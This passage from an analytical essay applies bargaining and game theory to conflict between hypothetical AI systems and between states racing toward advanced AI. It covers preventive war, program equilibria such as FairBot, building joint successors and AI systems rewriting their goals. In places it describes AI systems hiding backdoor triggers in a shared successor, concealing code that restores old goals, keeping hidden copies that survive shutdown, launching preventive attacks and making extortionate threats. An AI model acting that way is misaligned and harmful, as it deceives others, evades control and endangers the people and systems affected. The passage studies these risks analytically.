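War becomes possible when a small concession causes a jump in one side's chance of winning, as when a state gains a mountain pass. If the power station had a control room from which either system could shut off the other's supply, holding it might give B such a jump. Powell found that how large the jump must be depends on who makes the offers. If the side that wants more makes take-it-or-leave-it offers, patient parties may fight over a jump of any size. If the other side makes them, it keeps the savings from peace and so can concede more. War then requires a jump greater than d/(1 − d), where d is the share of the resource that war destroys. If war destroys a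 tenth, the threshold is about 11 percentage points.

Power can also shift inside one of the parties. In another of Powell's models, a government may fight because a settlement would weaken its hold on office. Suppose a ruling faction gets 90% of its country's resources while it governs and 10% if it loses office. It has a 50% chance of keeping office after a settlement and a 90% chance after a victory. The country has a 60% chance of winning a war, which would destroy 10 of the 100 units at stake. War is worth about 44 units to the faction, so a settlement would have to give the country about 89 units for the faction to do as well. The opponent would concede no more than 64. The country as a whole would gain from any settlement above 54, but the faction's rivals cannot credibly promise to share power with it after a settlement. An AI system with a single goal would not have this problem,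 though the governments and companies that control AI systems might.

### The cost of permanent deterrence

Powell described a separate cause of war that does not require a power shift. Suppose the station delivers 100 units a year indefinitely, A and B are equally strong and split the output evenly, and each has to use 8 units a year on defence to deter the other. Each has 42 units left for its own projects. A war would destroy a tenth of the station, but the winner would no longer need defences, so it would have 90 units a year. A fifty-fifty chance of 90 is worth 45, which is more than 42, so both sides would rather fight than guard against each other forever. If defence took only 4 units each, peace would be worth 46 to each and they would not fight.

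For patient parties, war becomes attractive when it destroys less than the two sides spend on deterrence, even if neither gains from attacking by surprise. This is still a commitment problem, because if both could bind themselves not to attack, they could give up their defences and have 50 units each.

President Eisenhower considered this possibility in 1953, when he wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. In that case, he thought, his government would have to ask whether it had a duty to start a war at the best moment. He apparently expected deterrence to work but worried about paying for it forever.

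AI systems that expect to last a very long time would have reason to make the same comparison. Victory frees the resources spent on defence only if the winner has no other rivals to guard against. If a third system of similar strength remained, the winner would still need most of its defences and would have less to gain from war.

### How fast could AI systems gain power?

Powell noted in 2004 that differences in economic growth probably shift military power too slowly to cause wars between states in this way, although he found it hard to put realistic numbers into such simple models. An AI system that improves its own design, or builds more capable successors, might gain on a rival much faster than a state could through economic growth. A would also need to know whether B's promises would bind B's successors. Only relative power matters, however, so if A and B improve at the same rate and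 their odds of winning stay the same, neither has a reason for preventive war.

A slower shift gives the rising side more time to compensate the declining side. The table shows three cases in which A's chance of winning falls from 0.8 to 0.3. The station delivers 100 units per period, and a war destroys a tenth of the remaining supply.

| How A's chance falls | Total periods | War now is worth to A | The most B can credibly give A |
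|---|---|---|---|
| At once, after the first period | 10 | 720 | 433 |
| In equal steps until the tenth period | 10 | 720 | 769 |
| In equal steps until the tenth period | 100 | 7,200 | 4,267 |

In the second case, A stays strong long enough for B to secure peace by giving A electricity from the early periods. In the third, A's strength declines just as slowly, but nearly all the electricity arrives after B has become the stronger side. Whether a shift is slow enough for a settlement therefore depends on how long the resource will last. If two AI systems are contesting resources that would last for millions of years, even a shift that takes decades may be too fast.

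War is certain when Powell's condition holds, but many smaller shifts in power can together lead to war even if none of them meets the condition alone. Patient parties cannot remove the danger of a large shift just by renegotiating more often, because B can wait until the shift is complete and then demand more.

Uncertainty about the shift can help prevent war. In the two-period example, suppose B is working on an upgrade that will lower A's chance of winning to 0.3 if it succeeds and leave it at 0.8 if it fails. Both will know the result before they bargain again. If the upgrade fails, B can credibly leave A 90 units in the second period instead of 40. A therefore attacks before the result is known only if it thinks the upgrade has more than an 80% chance of success. But if the contest lasts ten periods and war destroys a tenth of the supply, A attacks if it puts that chance above about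 29%, because it has more at stake in later periods.

### Negotiating over power itself

The preventive war example assumes that B will become stronger no matter what the two sides agree to. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asked why a rising state would not give up some of its future strength to avoid being attacked. In his two-period model, states can bargain over military resources as well as territory, and war never happens in equilibrium, however large or rapid the shift in power would otherwise have been.

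Suppose B limits its growth so that A's chance of winning falls to 0.5 instead of 0.3. War in the second period is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 to B, so B can credibly leave A 60 units. Adding the 100 units A receives in the first period, A gets 160 and B gets 40, which is the split B could not credibly promise before. B keeps 10 units more than it would expect from war and gives up the strength that would have let it break the deal.

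States have often bargained over power in this way. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the fleets of Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy, and led to the destruction of 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. In 1951, France, West Germany and other countries placed coal and steel, which they would need for war, under a common authority. AI systems might similarly postpone an upgrade, give up processors or put chip factories under joint control.

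Such bargains may also explain why pre-emptive wars are rare. Chadefaux suggested that states often avoid dangerous imbalances before anyone is tempted to attack. A state that expects its growth to alarm a neighbour may also hold back without a formal agreement, so the historical record would understate how often states hold back.

Chadefaux identified several ways bargaining over power can fail. Some capabilities come in large steps, such as a first nuclear weapon, so a state cannot give up just the right amount. Others, such as experience or technical knowledge, cannot be handed over at all. He thought this second problem mattered less because a state usually needs material resources to turn knowledge into military power. For example, B could not easily forget how to build a better AI system, but it could limit the processors it uses to run one. The limit would have to be stricter if that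 knowledge let B do much more with each processor.

The problem is harder when the same resource provides both benefits and power. B uses processors to design telescopes but could also use them to plan an attack. Giving up enough processors to reassure A might sacrifice too much of B's goal. Chadefaux found that war can happen here when the odds of winning depend strongly on each side's share of the resource and the rising side cares less about the future than the declining one. An impatient B would not give up benefits now for greater strength later, and a patient A would fight to avoid its decline.

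Mistrust of promises is likely to be a common problem with AI. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that traditional arms control suits AI badly because its civilian and military uses are so closely connected that inspectors would have to look deep into a country's economic and military secrets. They propose that leading states and companies agree on standards that make military systems distinguishable from civilian ones, such as separate hardware. Two AI systems might need less separation if they could inspect each other more closely than states can.

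### War between states over AI

The same reasoning suggests that states might fight before one of them obtains superintelligence. A state with a decisive lead in AI might be able to disarm its rivals or outgrow them so far that nobody could punish it for breaking a treaty. Its rivals would therefore have little reason to trust a promise, made before it gained that lead, to share the benefits or leave them alone. They might attack while they still could, even if they would gladly accept a world in which the leading state kept its word.

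Katzke (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence increases the risk of war between great powers if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and states put their survival first. These assumptions are often used to justify an American race. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a form of deterrence based on fear of a rival gaining that advantage, called mutually assured AI malfunction. As Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) summarize it in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a state that made an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI would face preventive sabotage by its rivals.

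*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, developed a framework for judging the pressure to attack. According to the later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* (quoted in Clark 2025, *Import AI 430*), leaders might "roll the iron dice" and go to war if they believed that AI would permanently leave them at the mercy of enemies bent on their destruction. They would also have to believe that force could prevent this without starting a general war that might destroy them anyway.

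Force might not prevent the power shift. Burdette and Demelash argue that the development of artificial general intelligence doesn't depend on a few vulnerable sites. The two-period example assumes that a war settles who gets everything afterwards. If an attack only delayed a rival's program by a year or two, the attacker would suffer the damage and retaliation and then face the same power shift.

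Fearon has since challenged the assumption that AI would cause such a large shift. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, he argues that even a state with much better AI could not reliably escape nuclear retaliation. To disarm a nuclear rival, it would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden weapons almost simultaneously. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to succeed, and nobody could test the operation beforehand. The defender could add decoys, choose its movements at random or disconnect its weapons from outside networks. Even a perfect missile defence would not be enough, because the rival could smuggle nuclear weapons into the attacker's territory.

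On this account, better AI might help a state win on the battlefield without making it safe to invade a nuclear power. Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of catastrophe. The weaker side may win such a crisis if it cares more about the outcome. A lead in AI would therefore shift bargaining power less than its advocates expect, and a preventive attack on a nuclear state would still be extremely dangerous for the attacker.

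Fearon also expects AI to change military power more slowly than it generates ideas. Building and using even a brilliantly designed weapon still requires factories, supplies, training and thousands of decisions by people with conflicting interests, which would give rivals some time to respond. He allows that an AI able to control the minds of a country's leaders would defeat these defences. But he argues that if one may assume any power that the laws of physics permit, the only rational policy would be to destroy all work on AI immediately, and racing to build it would make little sense.

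This is a strong argument against the wisdom of preventive war, but leaders may act on a mistaken estimate. In the same collection, Karl Mueller stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, even if a disarming strike is technically impossible. Miles Brundage warns that a state could feel compelled to strike first if it thought a rival was about to neutralize its nuclear deterrent. Fearon himself considers a planned first strike unlikely but says that fear of the other side attacking first could still be dangerous in a crisis.

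RAND's research summary *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* notes that uncertainty about AI might strengthen the pressure for preventive action or discourage leaders from taking a huge risk to prevent a danger they can't clearly see. Sarah Kreps, writing in the same collection as Fearon, thinks the greatest danger is a long period when states don't know how close their rivals are. She suggests that faster and more open development could be safer because it would give states a shared picture of what to expect. Brundage disagrees about speed because competition already leads developers to neglect safety and security. Openness would also do little to prevent war if it revealed a large power shift and the leading state could not credibly promise not to exploit it.

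Katzke is more hopeful about an agreement to stop the race. He describes the race as a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma, because each side prefers restraint if it is confident that the other will also hold back. The states would therefore need reliable assurance about each other's conduct, but would not have to overcome a constant temptation to cheat. This depends on the payoffs. A state would still have a reason to cheat if it could gain lasting dominance by secretly continuing after its rival stopped, and valued that dominance above a shared halt.

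Other proposals try to make an attack less tempting even if the race continues. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects threats of preventive strikes and favours mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. RAND, an American research organization, published a strategy called AGI Rideout, under which the United States would strengthen its AI industry against disruption and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. Mueller adds that states can threaten retaliation or offer inducements such as shared technology. The threat of retaliation is a weaker deterrent against sabotage or cyberattacks, because the victim may not know who was responsible.

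Fearon's argument for stability between nuclear states would apply to AI systems only if they had a comparable way to retaliate after a surprise attack. A system with hidden copies and independently powered weapons might be dangerous to attack even after its rival had become much more capable. A system that ran in one data centre would have no such protection, so it could have a much stronger reason to strike first if it expected its rival to be upgraded.

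## How AI systems might make binding agreements

Most of the deals that failed in the previous section would have worked if A and B could have bound themselves to keep them. States rely on reputation and the threat of retaliation to enforce agreements. Because AI systems are software, each might also be able to write its promise into the program that controls its behaviour and let the other side read the program.

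### Programs that read each other

In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz modelled this idea as a *program game*, in which each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other's source code and then outputs an action for its player.

This example uses the two equally strong systems from the discussion of striking first. War destroys a tenth of the 100 units, and a side that attacks a peaceful opponent wins with probability 0.6. If both attack at once, each has an even chance of winning. The table shows the units A and B can expect, with A's first.

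| | B keeps the peace | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the peace | 50, 50 | 36, 54 |
| A attacks | 54, 36 | 45, 45 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. A and B each do better by attacking, whatever the other does, so without commitments both attack and expect 45 units each.

Now suppose both submit a program that keeps the peace if the other program's text is identical to its own and attacks otherwise. The programs match, so A and B get 50 units each. If B submitted anything else, A's program would attack and B would get 45 units at most. Neither side can gain by changing only its own program, so the pair is a *program equilibrium*. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls this program CliqueBot and notes that Howard and McAfee had each described a similar one earlier.

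CliqueBots are programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that even a trivial difference, such as an added comment, would make two of them defect against each other. Systems from different developers would almost never have identical code. A program could carry a list of other programs to accept, but its designers would have to think of every suitable partner in advance. Barasz and colleagues expected a population of CliqueBots to resemble "an all-out war between incompatible cliques".

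### Cooperation based on proof

A more robust program examines what its opponent will do instead of how the opponent's code is written. FairBot, also described by Barasz and colleagues, searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will keep the peace with it. It keeps the peace if it finds one and attacks otherwise. No opponent can exploit FairBot as long as its proof system proves only true statements.

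When two FairBots meet, each finds the proof it is searching for, even though A's program needs a proof about B's program, whose behaviour depends on a proof about A's. Both searches succeed because of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Whenever a proof system that includes basic arithmetic can prove the claim "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself.

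Let the statement be "both programs keep the peace". The argument then runs as follows:

1. A proof of the statement would also prove that each program keeps the peace.
2. A's program would find the proof about B's and keep the peace, and B's program would do the same with the proof about A's.
3. So if the statement has a proof, it is true. This follows from the code of the two programs, so the proof system can prove it.
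4. By Löb's theorem, the system can also prove the statement itself.
5. Both programs find that proof and keep the peace.

The two FairBots don't need identical code. They can use different programming languages and even somewhat different proof systems.

Small changes in the rule can reverse the result. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, describe a program that attacks only if it finds a proof that its opponent will attack. Two copies of it attack each other if they can search long enough, even though the program sounds more trusting than FairBot. A proof that both attack would make both attack, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

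Real programs cannot search forever, so Critch and colleagues give theirs a maximum proof length. With a limit of 10 characters, the trusting program couldn't prove that an opponent programmed to always attack would attack. A limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, would be more than enough. FairBot also still cooperates with itself if the limit is high enough. Duclaux and colleagues have since checked results of this kind with Lean 4, a program for verifying mathematical proofs.

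FairBot also keeps the peace with a program that never attacks anyone. Barasz and colleagues count this as a flaw, because attacking such a program would bring 54 units instead of 50. Their PrudentBot also requires proof that its opponent would attack a program that always attacks. It keeps the peace with FairBot and with copies of itself but attacks programs that never attack. A system that expects to meet PrudentBots therefore has to show both that it is peaceful and that it would fight back.

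### Cooperation based on simulation

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) notes that if a program's opponent is a large neural network, it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about what the opponent will output. The program could instead run its opponent and see what it does. But if each program simulates the other, the simulated copies will also start simulations, and neither program will ever finish.

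Oesterheld (2018) solved this with randomness in *Robust program equilibrium*. With a small probability ε, his program keeps the peace without simulating the other program first. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would act against it and copies that action.

Suppose A and B both use this program with ε at 5%. A's program usually runs B's, which usually runs A's again, and so on. Each program has a 5% chance of keeping the peace without running the other, which ends the chain, so the chain contains 20 programs on average. Every earlier program copies the choice of the program it ran, so A and B always keep the peace.

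Against an opponent that always attacked, this program would be peaceful only 5% of the time. The opponent would average 0.05 × 54 + 0.95 × 45 = 45.45 units, less than the 50 it would get from peace. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. DiGiovanni and Clifton used the same technique in their program for disclosing private information.

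Programs of the two kinds can also cooperate with each other, as Oesterheld (2022) discusses in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma*. Suppose A simulates B and copies its choice, while B keeps the peace if it can prove that A will. A proof that B keeps the peace would also show that A does, which would lead B to keep the peace. By Löb's theorem, such a proof therefore exists, and both keep the peace. Researchers disagree about which method needs less computation. Oesterheld has argued that simulation does. Critch and colleagues reply that proof can be faster if a program first tests the hypotheses that would close the loop, as in the five steps above.

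Simulation becomes harder with three players. Each program would have to simulate two others, so with ε at 5% it would start 1.9 new simulations on average, and the number of simulations would grow without limit. Simulating one randomly chosen opponent doesn't always work either. If A sees B attack in a simulation, A would not know whether B is the aggressor or is punishing C for an attack in a deeper simulation, so it would not know which of them to punish.

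Cooper and colleagues prevent programs from simulating each other forever by giving them all the same sequence of random numbers. The sequence determines how many levels of simulation to run, and each simulated program starts further along it, so every chain of simulations ends. They also prove that without shared randomness, programs that rely on simulation cannot sustain some of the outcomes that exact matching can.

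### The commitment folk theorem

Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is one case of a much more general result. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, consider any game with two players and a finite number of actions. They prove that with suitable commitments, an outcome can be an equilibrium if it meets two conditions. It must be feasible, meaning that some joint plan, possibly including a lottery, would produce it. It must also give each player i at least

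min over the other's strategies of (max over i's own strategies of i's payoff)

This is the most player i could get by responding to the other player's strategy, if the other player chose that strategy to keep i's payoff as low as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, it is 45 units for each side. The commitments are voluntary, so either player can decline to make one and play the original game.

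Conditional commitments need careful wording. Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that each advertise a price $50 below the other's. No pair of prices could satisfy both advertisements. The theorem avoids such contradictions by making each commitment depend on the text of the other rather than on the resulting action.

In the proof, each player submits a plan, a fallback action, and a number between 0 and 1. If the plans match, the players add the two numbers, drop the whole-number part of the sum, and use the remaining fraction to draw the lottery. If the plans differ, each player carries out its fallback action, which it has chosen to hold the other down to the minimum.

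This could let A and B settle who gets a prize they can't divide. Suppose they agree that A gets the whole power station if the fractional part of the sum is below 0.6. A submits 0.7 and B submits 0.8. The sum is 1.5, so the fractional part is 0.5 and A wins. As long as one of them picks its number at random, the other can't influence the odds. B's commitment already requires it to give up the station if it loses, so A doesn't have to trust B to accept the result.

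Each player's number has to stay secret until both players have submitted theirs. For a fair coin toss, Kalai and colleagues suggest that each player publish a large number that is the product of either two or three primes. In practice, nobody else can tell how many primes were used, but the number's creator can later prove it by revealing them. One player wins if both products have the same number of prime factors, and the other wins if they don't.

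The shared draw can substantially raise both players' average payoffs. In one of their examples, two players each choose whether to fight for a prize or give it up. If only one fights, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both fight, they get 2 each, and if both give up the prize, they get nothing. The best equal result they can reach by randomizing separately is an average of 3⅛ each, when each fights with probability 5/8. If they use a joint coin toss to decide who gives up the prize, they average 5 each.

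Bad outcomes can be equilibria too. Suppose A and B can divide the power station in any proportion. Every split that gives each of them at least 45 units meets the two conditions, but so does an arrangement that wastes 8 units and gives each side 46. If each program attacks any opponent that refuses to accept the waste, a side that refuses alone gets only 45. War is also an equilibrium, because if both programs always attack, neither side gains by making only its own program peaceful.

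The parties therefore still have to settle on the same commitment. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a real estate office with a large stack of possible contracts, where a sale goes through only if the buyer and seller sign the same one. The parties are fairly likely to choose the same commitment if they talk beforehand. *Commitment Design* (Xiong 2018, preliminary draft) claims that a suitable protocol can always achieve an efficient outcome, but the parties would first have to agree to use it.

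### Building a joint successor

Program games assume that the program a player submits controls what the player does. A and B could make sure of this by building a successor system together and handing their resources over to it. They would then need to understand only the successor, not each other's minds. The successor could pursue a merged goal or, as Clifton suggests, act according to a treaty. A and B would have to design and build it, transfer their resources and shut themselves down, and either could cheat at any stage.

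While the systems are designing their shared successor, the more capable one could hide a flaw that only it would recognize, such as a trigger that makes the successor serve it alone. A simple design that the weaker system can check for itself reduces this risk. A system that is growing stronger could also drag out the talks to get better terms later.

The two systems would then build the successor at a site that both monitor. Either could try to swap a component, tamper with the sensors or supply manufacturing tools that insert hidden code. Each should therefore bring its own instruments, and they could take apart randomly chosen components to inspect them. Construction also takes time, so a system that expects to fall behind before the successor is finished has the same reason to attack as in a preventive war.

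Transferring resources to the successor is risky because whoever goes first becomes weaker. Suppose A and B hold 50 units each and expect the successor to produce as much for each of them as 50 units would. Their chances of winning a war are proportional to what they hold, striking first brings no advantage, and war destroys a tenth of everything. A transfers 10 units to the successor, which cannot yet defend itself, and B attacks instead of making its own transfer. B has 50 units against A's 40, so it wins with probability 5/9 and expects to get 5/9 of the 90 units that survive, or 50 units. The merger offers B the same amount, so B would gain by attacking if A's first transfer were any larger.

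By the same calculation, no later step can safely exceed a fifth of what each side still holds. Steps that keep shrinking would never complete the transfer, so the successor has to become able to fight before the transfer is complete. If it sides with whichever party has kept to the schedule, B's opponents always control at least half of the 100 units, so B can get at most 45 units by cheating, and less after every round. The successor would need a reliable way to tell who had cheated, since B might try to make A look guilty.

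In the final stage, each system would prefer the other to shut down first. By then the successor would control almost everything, so a system that refused to shut down would have little power. A hidden copy with its own weapons, or with knowledge of a weakness in the successor, would be more dangerous. The successor could supervise both shutdowns and reserve some resources to deal with any copy that appeared later.

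### Changing one's own goals

An AI system might also make its promises credible by changing what it wants. James Miller, Roman Yampolskiy and Olle Häggström explore this possibility in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*. The orthogonality thesis is the idea that an AI of almost any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. If more intelligent systems rewrite their goals to influence others, their goals depend partly on their intelligence.

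An AI normally has a strong reason to keep its goals. A system whose goal is to make paperclips will judge a proposed new goal by how many paperclips it would lead to. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström therefore expect an AI to change its goals only if it expects the change to serve its current goals better, it cares how others treat it, and others can at least partly observe its goals. A system far more powerful than all others would not care how they treat it.

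The two-period example of preventive war meets all three conditions if A can inspect B's goals. B could not credibly promise to accept 40 units in the second period, because it could get 60 by fighting. Suppose B changes its utility function so that breaking the agreement counts as a loss of 25 units. Fighting is then worth 35 to B, so it will keep its promise. A can accept the deal, and B ends up with 40 units instead of the 30 it would expect from an immediate war.

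B would do even better if A wrongly believed that B had changed its goals. B could hide code that would later restore its old goals. After the change, B would not want its old goals restored, so it might spend resources searching for such code. Other systems would also suspect hidden code and trust B less, so B would benefit from choosing goals that are easy to read in its code. Several systems could also submit their code to a neutral program that reports only their utility functions.

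Once others know that an AI system can rewrite itself so that it will keep an agreement, refusing to do so looks like a sign of dishonesty. This ability also makes reputation a weaker guarantee, because a system that breaks its word can later rewrite itself to regain trust.

A system that agrees to a series of changes to its goal can end up working against its original one. In one of the paper's examples, a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer both adopt a goal that gives equal weight to each product. They then meet a powerful third system whose goal is to have more thumbtacks and fewer paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt that goal. They agree because, under their shared goal, the extra thumbtacks outweigh the lost paperclips. The original paperclip maximizer has then voluntarily adopted a goal that opposes paperclips. It could have prevented this by making its first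 change conditional on never accepting a later one that was worse by its original goal.

Intense competition could also lead AI systems to give up most of their original goals. Suppose many systems with the same technology compete for resources they need to survive, and those that give more weight to being good partners attract better allies. Each system gains a slight advantage by giving up a little more of its original goal. Unless they agree on a limit, the survivors could end up caring about almost nothing except influencing one another.

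### Obstacles to verification

All of these methods depend on how sure each side is that the other's commitment is real. Suppose B shows A a FairBot, but A thinks the program controls B's weapons only with probability v, and expects B to attack otherwise. If A keeps the peace, it expects 50v + 36(1 − v) units. If A attacks, it expects 45 whether or not the program is in control, because a real FairBot would attack too. A should keep the peace only if v is above 9/14, or about 64%. If a surprise attack succeeded with probability 0.9 instead of 0.6, A would need to be about 88% sure.

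Inspecting the program once is not enough, because B could replace it afterwards. A would need continued access to B's machines, or B would have to run the program on hardware that nobody can alter. The cryptographic methods described earlier can't show that the same program will still control B's actions next year.

Neural networks make the problem harder. Simulation works on a network nobody understands, but one run shows only what the network does in one situation. B might behave differently with other memories or after further training. Critch and colleagues point out that programs that require proof give others a reason to become easier to understand. But two opaque systems that both relied on FairBot would attack each other, even if both were willing to keep the peace.

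In practice, one AI system might be able to question another without seeing its parameters, or might know only which company built it. Duclaux and colleagues model this as *partial transparency*, in which each program receives probabilities for what its opponent might be. If these probabilities don't depend on which program the opponent submits, the game becomes the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, where both players attack.

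B could also bind one copy of itself and leave a hidden copy free to attack. Proving that no such copy exists is very hard, but a copy needs processors, energy and weapons to do much damage, and A may find those easier to monitor. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström add that a system spread across light-years would have to store its code in many places, which would make its goals harder to conceal.

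Early AI systems may be able to start a war before they can inspect an opponent, design complete successors, or modify themselves. Clifton warns that such systems might be little better than humans at making credible promises. Making commitments somewhat more credible could also increase the losses from conflict, because it would encourage systems to commit to carrying out threats as well as to keeping the peace.

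## Disagreement over the terms and incompatible commitments

Even if A and B can prove their strength, read each other's programs and bind themselves to a deal, they still have to agree on who gets what. In the earlier example, war is worth 50 units to A and 30 to B, so the bargaining range runs from 50 to 70 units for A. A would like 69 units, and B would like 49. If each binds itself to its demand, they have made *incompatible commitments*, meaning binding demands that cannot all be met. The demands overlap by 18 units, and the resulting war destroys 20.

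### Rules for dividing the gains

A *bargaining solution* is a rule that selects one outcome from the set of possible deals, given the disagreement point. John Nash proposed the best-known one in 1950. Writing uA and uB for what a deal is worth to each side, and dA and dB for what each gets without one, the Nash solution is the deal that maximizes

(uA − dA) × (uB − dB)

Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a rival in 1975. Their solution is the efficient deal in which each side gets the same fraction of its largest possible gain:

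(uA − dA) / (uB − dB) = (best possible uA − dA) / (best possible uB − dB)

The two rules agree when the parties are in similar positions but differ when one side has less to gain. Suppose A can use all 100 units, but B's furnaces can use only 50. Without a deal, both get nothing. If A gets x units and B gets the rest, the Nash product is x(100 − x), which is largest when each gets 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives A twice as much as B, or about 67 units to B's 33, because A could gain at most 100 units and B at most 50.

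Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, list two further rules that developers might choose. All four give these results in the example:

| Rule | What it selects | Units for A | Units for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Largest product of gains | 50 | 50 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Equal fractions of each side's largest possible gain | 67 | 33 |
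| Egalitarian | Largest gain for whoever gains less | 50 | 50 |
| Utilitarian | Largest total | 50 to 100 | 0 to 50 |

B can defend the Nash solution with a principle called independence of irrelevant alternatives. If B could use all 100 units, both Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky would select an even split. B's limit rules out only splits that give B more than 50, which neither rule would have selected, so B can argue that the limit should change nothing. A can reply that an even split gives B its maximum and A only half of its own, whereas Kalai–Smorodinsky gives each side two-thirds of its maximum.

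A can also appeal to the principle that better opportunities should not make anyone worse off, which the Nash solution can violate. Suppose A and B can choose among three plans or draw lots between them. One is worth 100 to B and nothing to A, one is worth 75 to each, and one is worth 100 to A and nothing to B. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both select the plan worth 75 to each. Now add a fourth plan, worth 100 to A and 70 to B. The Nash solution selects it, so adding the plan leaves B 5 units worse off. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution selects a lottery between the new plan and B's favourite, which is worth about 77 to each.

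The disagreement does not come from a mathematical error, so more intelligence would not obviously resolve it. If A insists on 67 units and B insists on 50, their demands add up to 117, which is more than there is to divide. Each might hold its position sincerely, or might have searched the literature for the rule that gives it the most.

### Agents trained to different standards

Companies that train AI systems separately could build in different rules for choosing between outcomes without intending any conflict. Stastny and colleagues call this *normative disagreement* and tested it in small games. In one, two players want to go to the same concert. If both choose Bach, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they choose differently, both get nothing. Bach gives the larger total, Stravinsky gives more to the worse-off player, and a shared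 coin toss between the two concerts gives the largest product of the players' average payoffs, which are 3 and 1.5.

If the game were symmetric, with Bach worth 3 and 2 to the two players and Stravinsky worth 2 and 3, every impartial rule would recommend a fair coin toss. Impartial rules can also exclude some demands in asymmetric games. No impartial rule would support a player who held out for an outcome worth 1 and 11 when another was worth 15 and 10. But two AI systems with different goals will rarely be in symmetric positions, and they may still have several reasonable rules to choose from.

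Stastny and colleagues used two training methods that usually produce cooperation. In one, an agent learns a joint plan that maximizes some measure of both players' welfare, and it punishes an opponent that departs from the plan. In the other, called LOLA, each agent accounts for how its moves will affect what the other learns. The researchers then paired agents that had trained separately. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and a coin-collecting game with one obvious way to cooperate, these agents typically cooperated. In the concert game and a lopsided coin game, they did slightly worse than agents trained together if they pursued the same measure of welfare, and much worse if they pursued different ones.

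In the lopsided coin game, the players earn the largest total reward by always collecting a certain coin together, but this benefits one of them more. A rule that also gives weight to equality sometimes lets the other player take a coin alone. Some agents classified such moves as cheating and punished them, although the opponent was following an impartial rule.

The researchers then gave agents a set of acceptable rules instead of a single rule. An agent switched rules when it noticed its opponent following a different one, and punished only behaviour that fit none of its acceptable rules. In the concert game, pairs of these agents failed to coordinate only when their sets had no rule in common.

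However, flexible agents are easier to exploit. An agent that accepts either of two rules will follow whichever one a stubborn opponent insists on. If A accepts both Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky but B accepts only Nash, A gets 50 units instead of 67. The developers of A and B therefore each have a reason to leave out the rule that gives their own system less, and if both do so, the systems have no rule in common and clash. These agents knew each other's payoffs exactly and chose from a short list of rules, so real systems could find it harder to tell whether an opponent is cheating or just following a different standard.

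### Threats and arms

The bargaining rules also reward preparing for a war that never happens. If A and B can both use every unit, Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky both give each side the value it expects from war plus half of what peace saves. A's share is then

dA + (100 − dA − dB) / 2 = 50 + (dA − dB) / 2

If war is worth 50 units to A and 30 to B, A gets 60 units. The formula depends on the difference between the two war values, so A gains as much by making war one unit worse for B as by making it one unit better for itself. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* describes this pattern in several related rules, in which payoffs depend on an imagined contest where each side maximizes its own utility minus the other's. A has a reason to arm as though it had a spite weight of 1, even if it has no spite.

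Suppose each system can build a weapon that makes war 10 units worse for the other. Building it uses 4 units of the builder's reserves. The table shows what A and B have after they make a deal, with A's result first.

| | B does not arm | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A does not arm | 60, 40 | 55, 41 |
| A arms | 61, 35 | 56, 36 |

Each side does better by arming, whatever the other does. If both arm, their weapons cancel out and the two sides agree on the same 60–40 split as before, but each has lost 4 units. The combined 8 units are a deadweight loss, although the weapons also make war less likely by widening the bargaining range from 20 units to 40.

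A and B could instead bargain on the basis of the weapons each *could* build, agree on a 60–40 split at once and build nothing. But each would have to believe the other's claims about what it could build, and building the weapon may be the easiest way to prove such a claim. An agreement not to arm would also work if they could enforce it.

Threats can change the split even when neither side wants a war. Suppose A and B each have 50 units and would leave each other alone if they never spoke. A then commits to cutting B's cables unless B hands over some of its units. Cutting them would reduce A's holdings to 45 units and B's to 20. With these new disagreement values, the formula gives A 62.5 units and B 37.5, so B loses 12.5 units to A because of the threat.

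Most people would call this extortion, but extortion is hard to define in a way that excludes ordinary bargaining. In the discussion of Samin's *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (2024), one commenter suggested that a statement is a threat only if carrying it out would leave the speaker worse off than never having made it. By this definition, A's statement that it will cut the cables is a threat, but a bank's warning that it will repossess a house if the owner stops paying is not, because repossession serves the bank's interests anyway.

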